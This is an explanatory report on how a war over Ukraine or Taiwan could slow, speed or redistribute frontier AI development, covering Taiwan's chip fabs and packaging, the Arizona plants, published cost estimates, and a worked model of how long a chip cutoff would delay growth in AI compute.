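# War Between Great Powers and the Development of Advanced AI: Ukraine, Taiwan and the Risks of Conflict

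## What AI development needs, and how war can reach it

A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They depend on chips from Taiwan, very large amounts of electricity and money, and international trade. A war between major states could cut off some of these supplies. It could also lead governments to spend heavily on AI, take control of AI companies, or abandon the rules and agreements that restrain AI. These are practical concerns in late 2026 because Russia has waged war in Ukraine since 2022 and there is an ongoing dispute over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

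Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the laboratories that build them. A general-purpose model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text, code and images and can do many kinds of task, from writing software to analyzing a legal question. The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive work, including research on AI itself. It has begun, and nobody knows how long it will last.

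### What frontier AI runs on

To train a model, engineers run data through tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Using the finished model also takes processors, and engineers call the computing power for both compute. Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a spring 2026 column in The Straits Times. Even chips made in American factories must go to Taiwan for packaging, the last step before they can work. The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. Companies have announced more than 100 chip projects there, worth over $500 billion, and on 4 December 2026 President Donald Trump attended the groundbreaking for an expansion in Arizona by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, as the Taiwanese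 news site UDN reported in *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定*. But factories take years to build, and for now Apple, Nvidia and other American chip designers have no other supplier of advanced chips at the scale they need.

The processors sit in data centres. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city, and their owners cannot move or hide them. An enemy could attack them with missiles or by hacking. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can already carry out destructive attacks on critical infrastructure in the United States. It expects that if American forces intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport.

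AI development also depends on money, a less tangible need that war could damage faster than the others. Technology companies spend on data centres years before the income arrives, so they can keep spending only as long as investors expect that income. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip factories would be "an economic apocalypse". His government was pressing chipmakers to move production to America, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. But the Straits Times column also predicts that a serious disruption would halt the American boom in AI investment and shake stock markets, where investors have bet heavily on it.

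Skilled people are scarce too, and war changes what they work on. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian computer scientist, used to make cameras that let owners watch their pets and throw them treats. After the invasion he turned to weapons, and he now runs two companies that make AI-guided drones, as he told NPR for *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

AI development depends on open trade in machines, materials, parts and fuel, which governments restrict even in peacetime. Export controls are laws that forbid or limit the sale of certain goods, such as AI chips, to certain countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to remote access, in which a customer uses advanced chips and servers over a network without owning them. The Chinese state-run paper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US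 relations* (2026) that two Chinese ministries objected. The truce in the two countries' trade war runs only until 10 January 2027.

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models. The best Chinese models, from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, are some months behind. The U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most capable competitor, with a large pool of talent, extensive data and government money, and reports that it aims to take the lead by 2030. Russia, the great power now at war, has no laboratory at the frontier and has the smallest part of any great power in building advanced AI.

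### Great powers, proxy wars and world wars

A great power is a state able to fight and influence events far beyond its own region. Today the great powers are mainly the United States, China and Russia. In a proxy war, an outside power arms, funds or directs one side instead of fighting its rival directly. In a world war, several great powers fight one another directly in more than one part of the world, as they did from 1914 to 1918 and from 1939 to 1945. American and Chinese troops last fought each other on a large scale in Korea, between 1950 and 1953.

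The war in Ukraine fits the definition of a proxy war on only one side, because Western states arm Ukraine without fighting Russia, while Russia fights with its own army. The definition does not imply that Ukraine fights on anyone else's behalf. Russia also receives outside help. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that North Korea sent more than 11,000 troops to Russia in 2024, and that Chinese exports of goods with both civilian and military uses help sustain Russian arms production.

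Smaller wars are becoming more common. The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any year since the Second World War, and the American agencies expect armed conflict to remain a possible threat to US interests through the end of the decade. But the great powers are still talking to each other. Trump, Xi Jinping of China and Vladimir Putin of Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). They remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade.

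### Ukraine and Taiwan in late 2026

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, and now holds around one-fifth of the country, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*. The front has moved little for two years. In March 2026 the American agencies still thought Russia had the upper hand, but that judgement is now out of date. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reports that Russia lost more ground than it gained in September and October. One Western government puts Russia's dead and seriously wounded in November at nearly 70,000, the most in any month of the war, according to Bloomberg's *Rusia sufre pérdidas militares récord mientras Ucrania recupera terreno* (2026). Ukrainian data from drone footage support the figure, though neither source is neutral. American mediators brought the two sides together in Abu Dhabi on 10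 and 11 November, where they agreed on a large prisoner exchange but nothing that would end the war. Russia demands all of Donbas, the eastern region that its troops have failed to capture in full. On 29 November President Volodymyr Zelensky offered to stop the fighting along the present front line, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. By 4 December the parties had set no date for further talks, and Russia was attacking Kyiv every day, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026).

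The dispute over Taiwan goes back to the Chinese Civil War, which ended in 1949 with the Communist Party in control of the mainland and its Nationalist opponents on the island. Taiwan has governed itself ever since. China regards it as a province and has never renounced the use of force to take it. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state but sells it weapons. China increased its pressure at sea in 2026. Early in November it assembled more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels for unannounced exercises, a senior Taiwanese security official told Reuters (*China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*). The Chinese coast guard has also patrolled the waters east of the island since June, most recently on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol*. Officials in Taipei see this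 as preparation for a blockade, in which armed force is used to stop traffic into and out of a territory. Coast guard patrols would suit a quarantine equally well, in which coast guard or customs officers control ships and aircraft and their government presents this as law enforcement, not war.

Politics on all three sides of the Taiwan dispute is unsettled. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, ABC News reported in *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The article also reported that a $14 billion arms package for the island, which Congress approved in January, still needed Trump's consent. Asked about the package on 4 December, Trump said only that a decision would come. In Taiwan's local elections on 28 November, the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects Beijing's claim to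 the island, went from five to ten of the 22 top posts. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this makes the party more likely to win the 2028 national elections.

The U.S. Intelligence Community concluded in March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification. It also judged that Chinese officials know a landing would be extremely difficult and could well fail. Only months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Defense News in *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The two assessments are compatible because the Pentagon was describing a capability and the agencies an intention, and a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a landing fleet. The agencies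 expect Beijing to weigh the readiness of its forces, Taiwanese politics, and whether the United States would intervene. The elections and the stalled arms package bear on two of these. The finding about 2027 covers only an invasion, and a blockade or quarantine could stop chip shipments without a landing.

### Four effects of war on AI

War can slow AI development, speed it up, change who leads it, or damage the means of managing it. A single war could do several of these at once.

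A war would slow AI development if it cut off something that development depends on, and Taiwan's chips are the clearest example. Laboratories could keep training models on the processors they already had, but they would have trouble scaling up, since each new generation of models has generally used more compute than the last.

Ukraine's drones are good evidence that war speeds up military uses of AI, but weak evidence that it speeds up frontier AI. Azhnyuk's company makes a small drone with an onboard computer that takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. The pilot picks the target, and software trained on hours of combat footage keeps the drone on course, so the enemy can't easily stop it by jamming the radio link. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it. But Azhnyuk says this software is very different from the AI in large data centres. Speeding up frontier AI would probably take a government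 willing to put its money and legal powers behind the largest laboratories.

A war that slows AI everywhere can still change the ranking of countries, because it may hurt one side more. A lead of some months is short compared with the length of a war; the fighting in Ukraine has lasted nearly five years. If a conflict held the American laboratories back for a year and left the Chinese ones untouched, the order would probably reverse. One of the main disputes about a Taiwan war is therefore how evenly it would hurt the two sides. The Straits Times column points out that American export controls have pushed China to build its own chip supply chain, which may mean China would lose less by disrupting the one that serves the United States.

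AI is managed through laws, safety tests, outside inspectors and talks between governments. These exist largely to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Trump and Xi agreed at their earlier meetings in 2026 to communicate better about the risks of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and in Shenzhen Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Such exchanges seem unlikely to survive a war between the two countries. War also encourages securitisation, the treatment of AI as a matter of national security, with secrecy and state control. Both could happen even if the war damaged no chip factories.

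Whether a slowdown would be bad depends partly on this last point. People who fear loss of control often want AI to advance more slowly, so that safety research can catch up. A war might slow AI development, but safety research might still not catch up if the war also ended the cooperation it needs.

### The AI race as a cause of war

AI development can also affect the risk of war. The American agencies write that leadership in new technologies increasingly defines global power, and that Beijing and Moscow could resort to force if they saw critical threats to their core interests. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker would have a motive for preventive war, attacking before it lost strength. The AI race also changes Taiwan's value to each side. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips protects the island from attack, an idea known as the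 silicon shield. The shield would weaken if China came to need those chips less, and export controls that aim to keep China behind in AI may be helping to reduce that need.

### Why the timing matters

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Better models can therefore help to build the next models sooner. As progress speeds up, a wartime delay of a given length would put the side that suffered it further behind. If, for illustration, the performance of the best systems on some measure triples every year, a laboratory six months ahead has systems about 1.7 times as good as its rival's. If AI systems doing research raise the pace to a tenfold gain each year, the same six-month lead makes its systems about 3.2 times as good.

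A serious objection is that writing code faster does not make experiments run faster. If laboratories are already short of processors, AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for them, and progress would speed up much less than the illustration assumes. But that would make chips more important, if anything. Once AI does the research, the same processors train the models and do the work of the staff, so a laboratory that lost its supply of new chips would lose growth in both training and research capacity. Conscripting some of its engineers would hurt it less than it would have a few years ago.

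Several political dates fall in the same years. The Pentagon tied its warning to the Chinese army's centenary in 2027. Taiwan holds national elections in 2028, and China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030.

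## How a conflict over Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips

Companies in several countries work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre, and the steps that are hardest to move elsewhere take place in Taiwan. The island's chipmakers rely on ships and aircraft to bring in fuel and materials and to carry all their exports.

### From design to server

American companies design most of the chips that train and run the strongest models. Nvidia is the largest, AMD is its main challenger, and Google and Amazon design processors for their own data centres. OpenAI recently joined them with a chip called Jalapeño, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Design takes engineers and software, so a war over Taiwan would not directly interrupt it. But none of these companies has a factory for advanced chips, so they send their designs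 to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. That foundry is nearly always TSMC.

TSMC's fabs build circuits in hundreds of precise steps on wafers, thin silicon discs that each hold many chips. The company took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. Another research firm, Counterpoint, put TSMC's share at 75 per cent in the third quarter, according to Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). These shares include TSMC's plants abroad, but it still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. Chips for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, according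 to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips range from 62 per cent to the 97 per cent that Treasury Secretary Bessent cited in January. The lowest comes from Bloomberg Economics and is based on factory capacity in 2024. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in 2022, gave 92 per cent, using 2021 data and counting only chips with circuits below a certain size. The higher figures are probably more accurate for AI chips, because much of the advanced capacity outside Taiwan belongs to Intel and Samsung, which use a good part of it for their own laptop and phone processors and have won few orders for AI chips.

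AI processors need data very quickly, so they draw it from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The chips are a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and the stacks are made by Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. In the third quarter of 2026 these companies took 37.8, 28.7 and 20.6 per cent of all DRAM revenue respectively, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Memory is the one major manufacturing step that happens mostly outside Taiwan. But South Korea lies close to the same sea lanes as Taiwan, and AI laboratories cannot use Korean memory until it has been joined to a processor.

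That step is advanced packaging. TSMC's method is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The older form mounts up to two processors and eight memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon with very fine wiring between them. AI chips have outgrown this slab, so the newer form, CoWoS-L, links the parts with small silicon bridges embedded in a larger base, as UDN's *AI晶片封裝面積持續放大 集邦：台積電CoWoS-L主流地位延續至2028年* explains. The research firm DIGITIMES expects chipmakers to ship 26 million high-end AI processors for data centres in 2027, and TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of them, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. TSMC does not yet have an advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan. Its first will be in Arizona.

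Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers, and this step also depends on Taiwan. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers on the island, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, and AMD's competing system relies on Taiwanese packaging firms and on the server makers Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Server assembly would be easier to move than the fabs or packaging lines, but companies would still have to rebuild a dense network of small suppliers elsewhere.

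### Quarantine

In a quarantine, Beijing might announce that all cargo for Taiwan must pass Chinese customs. In a scenario from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), coast guard and militia vessels would stop selected merchant ships while the navy waited nearby. Aircraft might have to declare their cargo or land in China for inspection. The rules for aircraft matter most for AI because finished processors are light and valuable enough to ship by air, while fuel and bulk chemicals come by sea.

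The effect would depend on what the inspectors chose to stop. They could let most goods through and hold up the processors bound for American data centres, or delay everything a little, raising insurance and freight costs. Supplies could shrink within days, but they could also recover within days because the fabs would have kept running. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a scenario that the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, set for its researchers. In it, a quarantine of Taiwan's main ports lasts several weeks and kills dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members. American warships escort merchant ships through the quarantine, and both sides then back down.

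A partial cut would not fall evenly on Taiwan's customers. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half and European officials thought their economies could cope. The delegates representing Taipei and Washington corrected them, saying that the Americans would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. This was only an exercise, and no government has promised to allocate chips this way, but it suggests that American AI laboratories could keep much of their supply during a limited quarantine while European carmakers and hospitals ran short.

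### Blockade

A full blockade would stop chip deliveries at once. Estimates differ on how long customers could hold out. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough for several months. Stocks vary by firm, and AI companies probably hold the least of the processors they need most, because they have been short of them for years and install new ones as soon as they arrive.

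Chip buyers also could not easily switch to another supplier. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) contrasts chips with oil, which countries can store or buy from another seller. A company that switches to a different chip must change its software and have its products certified again. Moving an existing design to another foundry is harder still, because engineers need years to adapt it to a different manufacturing process.

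A blockade would also cut off supplies the fabs need. Taiwan imports most of its energy, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he worries about whether the island's power supply can keep up with the company's growth even in peacetime, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The fabs also need foreign chemicals, spare parts and gases, including helium, which ran short during the 2026 Iran war. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and its engineers help keep them working. A fab that lacks any one of these inputs may have to stop, even if it has plenty of everything else.

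Bloomberg Economics thinks intact fabs could begin to recover once shipping resumed after a blockade, but exports might take months to restart if production had stopped. Its cost estimates assume a one-year blockade, though it expects a real one would end much sooner, because the United States and its allies would try to break it or China would call it off. It also considers a total blockade unlikely, since it would risk war without guaranteeing China control of the island.

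### Invasion

An invasion would combine a blockade with physical destruction. Bloomberg Economics expects it to open with missile strikes on Taiwan and perhaps on nearby American bases, along with cyber attacks or cuts to undersea cables. The strikes could damage fabs even if they were not targets, because many military targets are close to industry. Most of the chip industry is around Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to an amphibious landing, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Engineers might also refuse to go to work under fire.

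China could cut the supply of chips without invading. Stratechery's 2026 essay *TSMC Risk* points out that Chinese missiles could easily destroy the fabs. Such damage would be by far the hardest to undo. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, and that is in peacetime, with suppliers who can deliver. A Chinese defeat would not bring the chips back any sooner. In the German Marshall Fund's scenario for a major war, Chinese forces withdraw after several months of heavy fighting, having lost about 100,000 people, and the fabs would have been inside the war zone throughout.

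### Why a captured fab would probably not run

Even if China took the fabs undamaged, it would still need the people and suppliers who keep them running. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that draws on sources up to 2023, write that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. Those staff might flee, refuse to work or damage the equipment. Sabotage could be hard to detect. For example, a subtle fault in a photomask, a plate used to print one layer of a chip's circuits, would ruin wafers without causing any visible damage to the fab.

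*Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026) reports that news emerged in May 2024 of a remote shut-off built into ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and that the Dutch government ran simulated invasions to assess the risk. Even without a shut-off, the machines would gradually fail once ASML stopped sending parts and technicians.

Taiwan or its allies could also act first. Kumar reports that the United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to guard its fabs, and that a US Army journal has advocated bombing the fabs. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow them up itself. They argue that the threat would not deter Beijing, which wants the island for reasons other than chips, and that carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's economy and perhaps its morale. An evacuation would require knowing in advance which engineers are irreplaceable.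 Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage more believable.

The argument that captured fabs would stay idle is weakest in assuming that foreign suppliers would keep refusing to help. Yadav and Reason think sanctions would probably not last, because they would do so much damage to the countries imposing them. If sanctions ended, China might eventually restart the fabs, perhaps beginning with older kinds of chip that need less foreign help. That would matter a good deal for China's long-term prospects in AI. In the short run, it would make no difference to American laboratories, which would lose their main supplier whether the fabs were destroyed, idle or running under Chinese control.

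### Moving production out of Taiwan

American presidents have tried for years to bring chipmaking home, Joe Biden with subsidies and Donald Trump with threats of tariffs. The largest result is TSMC's complex in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company now plans ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as part of a $265 billion investment, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The Korea Times's *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion fab in Texas, but has told officials there that the decision depends on a tax break.

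The fab dates in the table come from Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026), and the packaging dates come from UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Amkor is an American packaging company.

| Plant in Arizona | What it makes | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first fab | 4-nanometre chips | Late 2024 |
| TSMC, second fab | 3-nanometre chips | Third quarter of 2027 |
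| Amkor | Packaging | Early 2028 |
| TSMC, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging, including CoWoS | Before 2029 |
| TSMC, third fab | 2-nanometre chips and their successors | By the end of the decade |

The nanometre figures are trade names for successive generations, and a smaller number means a newer one. TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since the end of 2025, so its Arizona production is several years behind. Part of the delay comes from an unofficial Taiwanese government rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first, according to Mickle.

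Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in April that the first Arizona fab's yield, the share of its chips that are usable, is close to that of the Taiwanese plants, as 정 reports in *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축*. At the ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had shipped millions of server processors from Arizona. Apple's Tim Cook expected more than 100 million chips from the state in 2026. The fab also makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. These counts don't measure what share of demand the fab could meet, because a phone chip takes up much less of a wafer than an AI processor.

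Packaging is the bigger gap, and until about 2028 it makes the American fabs weaker insurance against losing Taiwan's supply. If a blockade began next year, the Arizona fabs could keep making AI processors, but most of them could not be packaged. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* that TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in 2026 to expand packaging in Arizona.

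Other companies are expanding their packaging capacity mainly because TSMC cannot meet demand. Analysts expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to double from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028, with much of the growth in Arizona. They expect other packaging firms, chiefly ASE and Amkor, to reach the equivalent of 110,000, according to UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*. ASE is Taiwanese, so the same blockade would probably cut off part of this capacity. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, and its capacity is forecast to reach 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Amazon plans to use EMIB for some of its chips in 2027, and Google is expected to follow. But UDN's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量* reports that the wafers for these leading chips will still come from TSMC, whichever company packages them.

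Intel and Samsung could in principle also replace TSMC's fabs. Both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, a laptop processor from Intel and a phone chip from Samsung, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they lack customers. Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Taylor, Texas, and had no outside buyer there until Tesla signed up in July 2025. The US government cut the two companies' subsidies by a combined $2.3 billion because they had failed to find customers, then took a tenth of Intel in exchange for the money it still owed the company. Nvidia has since invested $5 billion in Intel, and Apple has been testing its manufacturing. According to Counterpoint, Samsung still has to raise the yield of its newest process before it can win many more orders.

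American officials have set much higher targets. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants 40 per cent of Taiwan's chipmaking in the United States, and Trump expects the country to have half the chip business by 2029. But SEMI, the global chip industry association, forecast that the United States would make about 10 per cent of the world's chips in 2030, the same share as in 2020, because Taiwan, China and others are also building fabs. The forecast covers all kinds of chips and was made before TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July. Fabs that TSMC began this year could add to American output before 2030, but only barely. The Council on Foreign Relations also points to shortages of labour and water, and doubts that the American plants will matter before the competition with China over AI is largely settled.

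### What a cutoff would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan is Bloomberg Economics' figure of about $10 trillion. When first published in January 2024, this equalled 10.2 per cent of the world's annual output, The Columbian reported. The February 2026 update puts the first-year loss at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent. A blockade would cost 5.3 per cent, which works out to nearly $6 trillion.

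Bloomberg Economics reaches these numbers by adding up damage from three causes. It assumes that factories which use chips cut their output in line with the missing supply. In a war, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent. It also assumes that trade between the United States and China stops entirely, that their allies impose high tariffs, and that a financial panic follows, about as sharp as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The modelled war lasts a year, stays in the region and never involves nuclear weapons. The results are sensitive to the first assumption. If every factory that depends on chips stopped completely, the global loss would exceed 15 per cent. Bloomberg Economics also warns that a crash in AI investment could make the American loss larger than it estimates.

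Estimates of how the economic losses from a war would be distributed have changed. In February Bloomberg Economics expected a war to cut output by 11 per cent in China, 6.6 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in South Korea. Leonard reports that by June it put the global loss at a little over 8 per cent and Germany's at about 14 per cent, roughly twice that of either the United States or China. That would mean the two countries suffer about equally, giving China less reason for restraint than the February figures implied.

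Rhodium Group's 2022 estimate of more than $2 trillion is much smaller than Bloomberg's, but the two can't be compared directly because Rhodium counts business at risk, not lost output. It covers only a blockade and adds up what would be at risk at the start: $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan, and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing. The estimate leaves out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects in other industries, and Rhodium calls it a floor.

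The chip industry's confidential study also dates from 2022, when the Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consultancy McKinsey to write it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had urged the industry to examine its dependence on Taiwan. The study concluded that losing the island's chips would cut American output by 11 per cent, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16 per cent, according to Mickle, who obtained a copy. The American figure is well above Bloomberg's, even though the study considered only the loss of chips, not a war. Outsiders cannot tell why, because the full study has never been published. All of these estimates cover whole economies, and AI processors are only a small part of the chips involved.

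### Why companies worry less than officials

Many of the companies that would lose most from a war over Taiwan have done little about the danger. In late 2021 the White House gave chip executives a secret briefing on Taiwan. They came away sceptical, because much of what they heard had already been in the news and they did not see why Xi would do something so harmful to China's economy. In July 2023 the directors of the CIA and of national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China might move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's Tim Cook later said he slept "with one eye open", but the companies placed no significant new orders for chips made in America, Mickle reports.

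Investors also seem calm. TSMC's shares fell 21 per cent in a month this autumn. Lahiri attributes the drop to a leadership crisis at Nvidia and tighter American export restrictions, although China also held unannounced exercises at sea that month.

The companies have a reasonable case on the likelihood of war. American intelligence agencies see no Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, and Bloomberg Economics considers its most probable scenario to be a moderate rise in tension that would cost the world 0.2 per cent of its output. Officials can also overstate the danger. Bessent's figure of 97 per cent was somewhat higher than the industry's own estimates.

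But a company can judge the odds correctly and still do too little. If the chance of a war were, for illustration, 1 per cent a year, and a war cost the world $10.6 trillion, the expected loss would be about $106 billion a year, enough to justify a lot of spending on spare factories. Each company would bear only a small part of that loss, but a company that bought American chips would bear all of their extra cost, more than 25 per cent, while its competitors kept buying in Taiwan. And if war came, its competitors would be ruined too. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey described the executives' reasoning to Mickle in almost those terms. Musk is an exception. People familiar with the matter said he sought Tesla's deal with Samsung in Texas partly because he feared an attack on Taiwan.

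Stratechery argues that companies will rarely pay to insure against a possible war, but will pay to escape a shortage that is already costing them sales. On this view, TSMC's inability to meet demand will do more to spread chipmaking around the world than any secret briefing about the risk of war. So far this has happened in packaging, where customers have turned to Intel and Amkor because TSMC's lines are full. Wafers are also in short supply, but the big AI chip designers have not yet left TSMC's fabs.

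## How long a chip cutoff would delay AI

If exports from Taiwan stopped tomorrow, today's AI models would keep running on the processors already installed, but AI laboratories would get few new ones. AI is unusually sensitive to a halt in deliveries because its installed chips are so new. At recent growth rates, about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

### How fast compute grows

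Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. If these additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock of computing power eventually grows at the same rate.

Direct estimates of the stock's growth are a little higher. An Epoch AI dataset shows the stock growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. A newer figure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold in a year. Growth has slowed since the surge of 2023, and 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable round figure for the growth a war would now interrupt.

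### A worked example

Suppose that installed compute would normally grow by a factor G each year, and that a war cuts off a share s of new supply for T years. Set the stock at the start of the war to 1. In peace it would reach G^T by the end, so the industry would add G^T − 1. In the war it adds only the surviving share of that:

stock = 1 + (1 − s)(G^T − 1)

To turn this into a delay, find how long normal growth would have taken to reach the same stock, and subtract that from the length of the war:

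delay = T − log(stock) ÷ log(G)

If the stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year (G = 2.5) and a two-year war (T = 2) cuts off 90 per cent of supply (s = 0.9), the stock would reach about 1.5 times its starting size by the end of the war, compared with 6.25 times in peace. Normal growth would have reached 1.5 times in less than six months, so the delay is about 1.5 years. If the war cut off 60 per cent of supply instead, the stock would reach 3.1 times its starting size and the delay would be about 0.8 years.

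A loss of 90 per cent is a fair guess for a full blockade in 2027, because TSMC does so much of the wafer-making and packaging for AI processors in Taiwan. The loss could be 60 per cent in a loose quarantine, or in a blockade that began after the Arizona packaging plants had opened.

The formula is based on the generous assumption that the surviving factories keep raising their output 2.5-fold a year throughout the war. The table also shows the delay if their output stays at its pre-war level.

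| Supply lost | Surviving output | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | keeps growing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 60% | stays flat | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 90% | keeps growing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | stays flat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

*Delay in years, by length of the cutoff, with G = 2.5.*

Whether the surviving factories' output keeps growing hardly matters in a short cutoff, but it matters a great deal in a long one. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a 60 per cent loss can never delay AI by more than a year, because factories running at 40 per cent of the trend are always one year behind it. If their output stays flat, the delay keeps lengthening.

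The delay would probably fall between the two. New fabs are slow to build, and projects already under way will raise American chipmaking capacity by only about half by 2030, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. But existing plants could switch from phone chips to AI processors, and better designs get more computing power out of the same wafer.

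The choice of growth rate matters less. A two-year loss of 90 per cent of supply causes a delay of 1.4 years when G is 3.3 and 1.5 years when G is 2.5. The higher rate does leave a larger shortfall after the two years, when the industry would have about a fifth of the compute it expected, compared with about a quarter at the lower rate. The shortfall would be worse still for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, because newer chips run them much more efficiently. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year in which compute grew 2.6-fold.

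### What the example leaves out

The example stops on the day the cutoff ends, but the eventual delay depends on how chip deliveries recover. If they jumped straight back to where they would have been without a war, the 1.5-year delay would shrink to about five months within a year, because the missing chips would soon be a small part of a much larger stock. Factories could do that only if they had kept expanding throughout the war. If they instead restarted at their pre-war output and grew from there, the delay would lengthen towards the full two years. If the fabs had been destroyed, building new ones would add two to three years.

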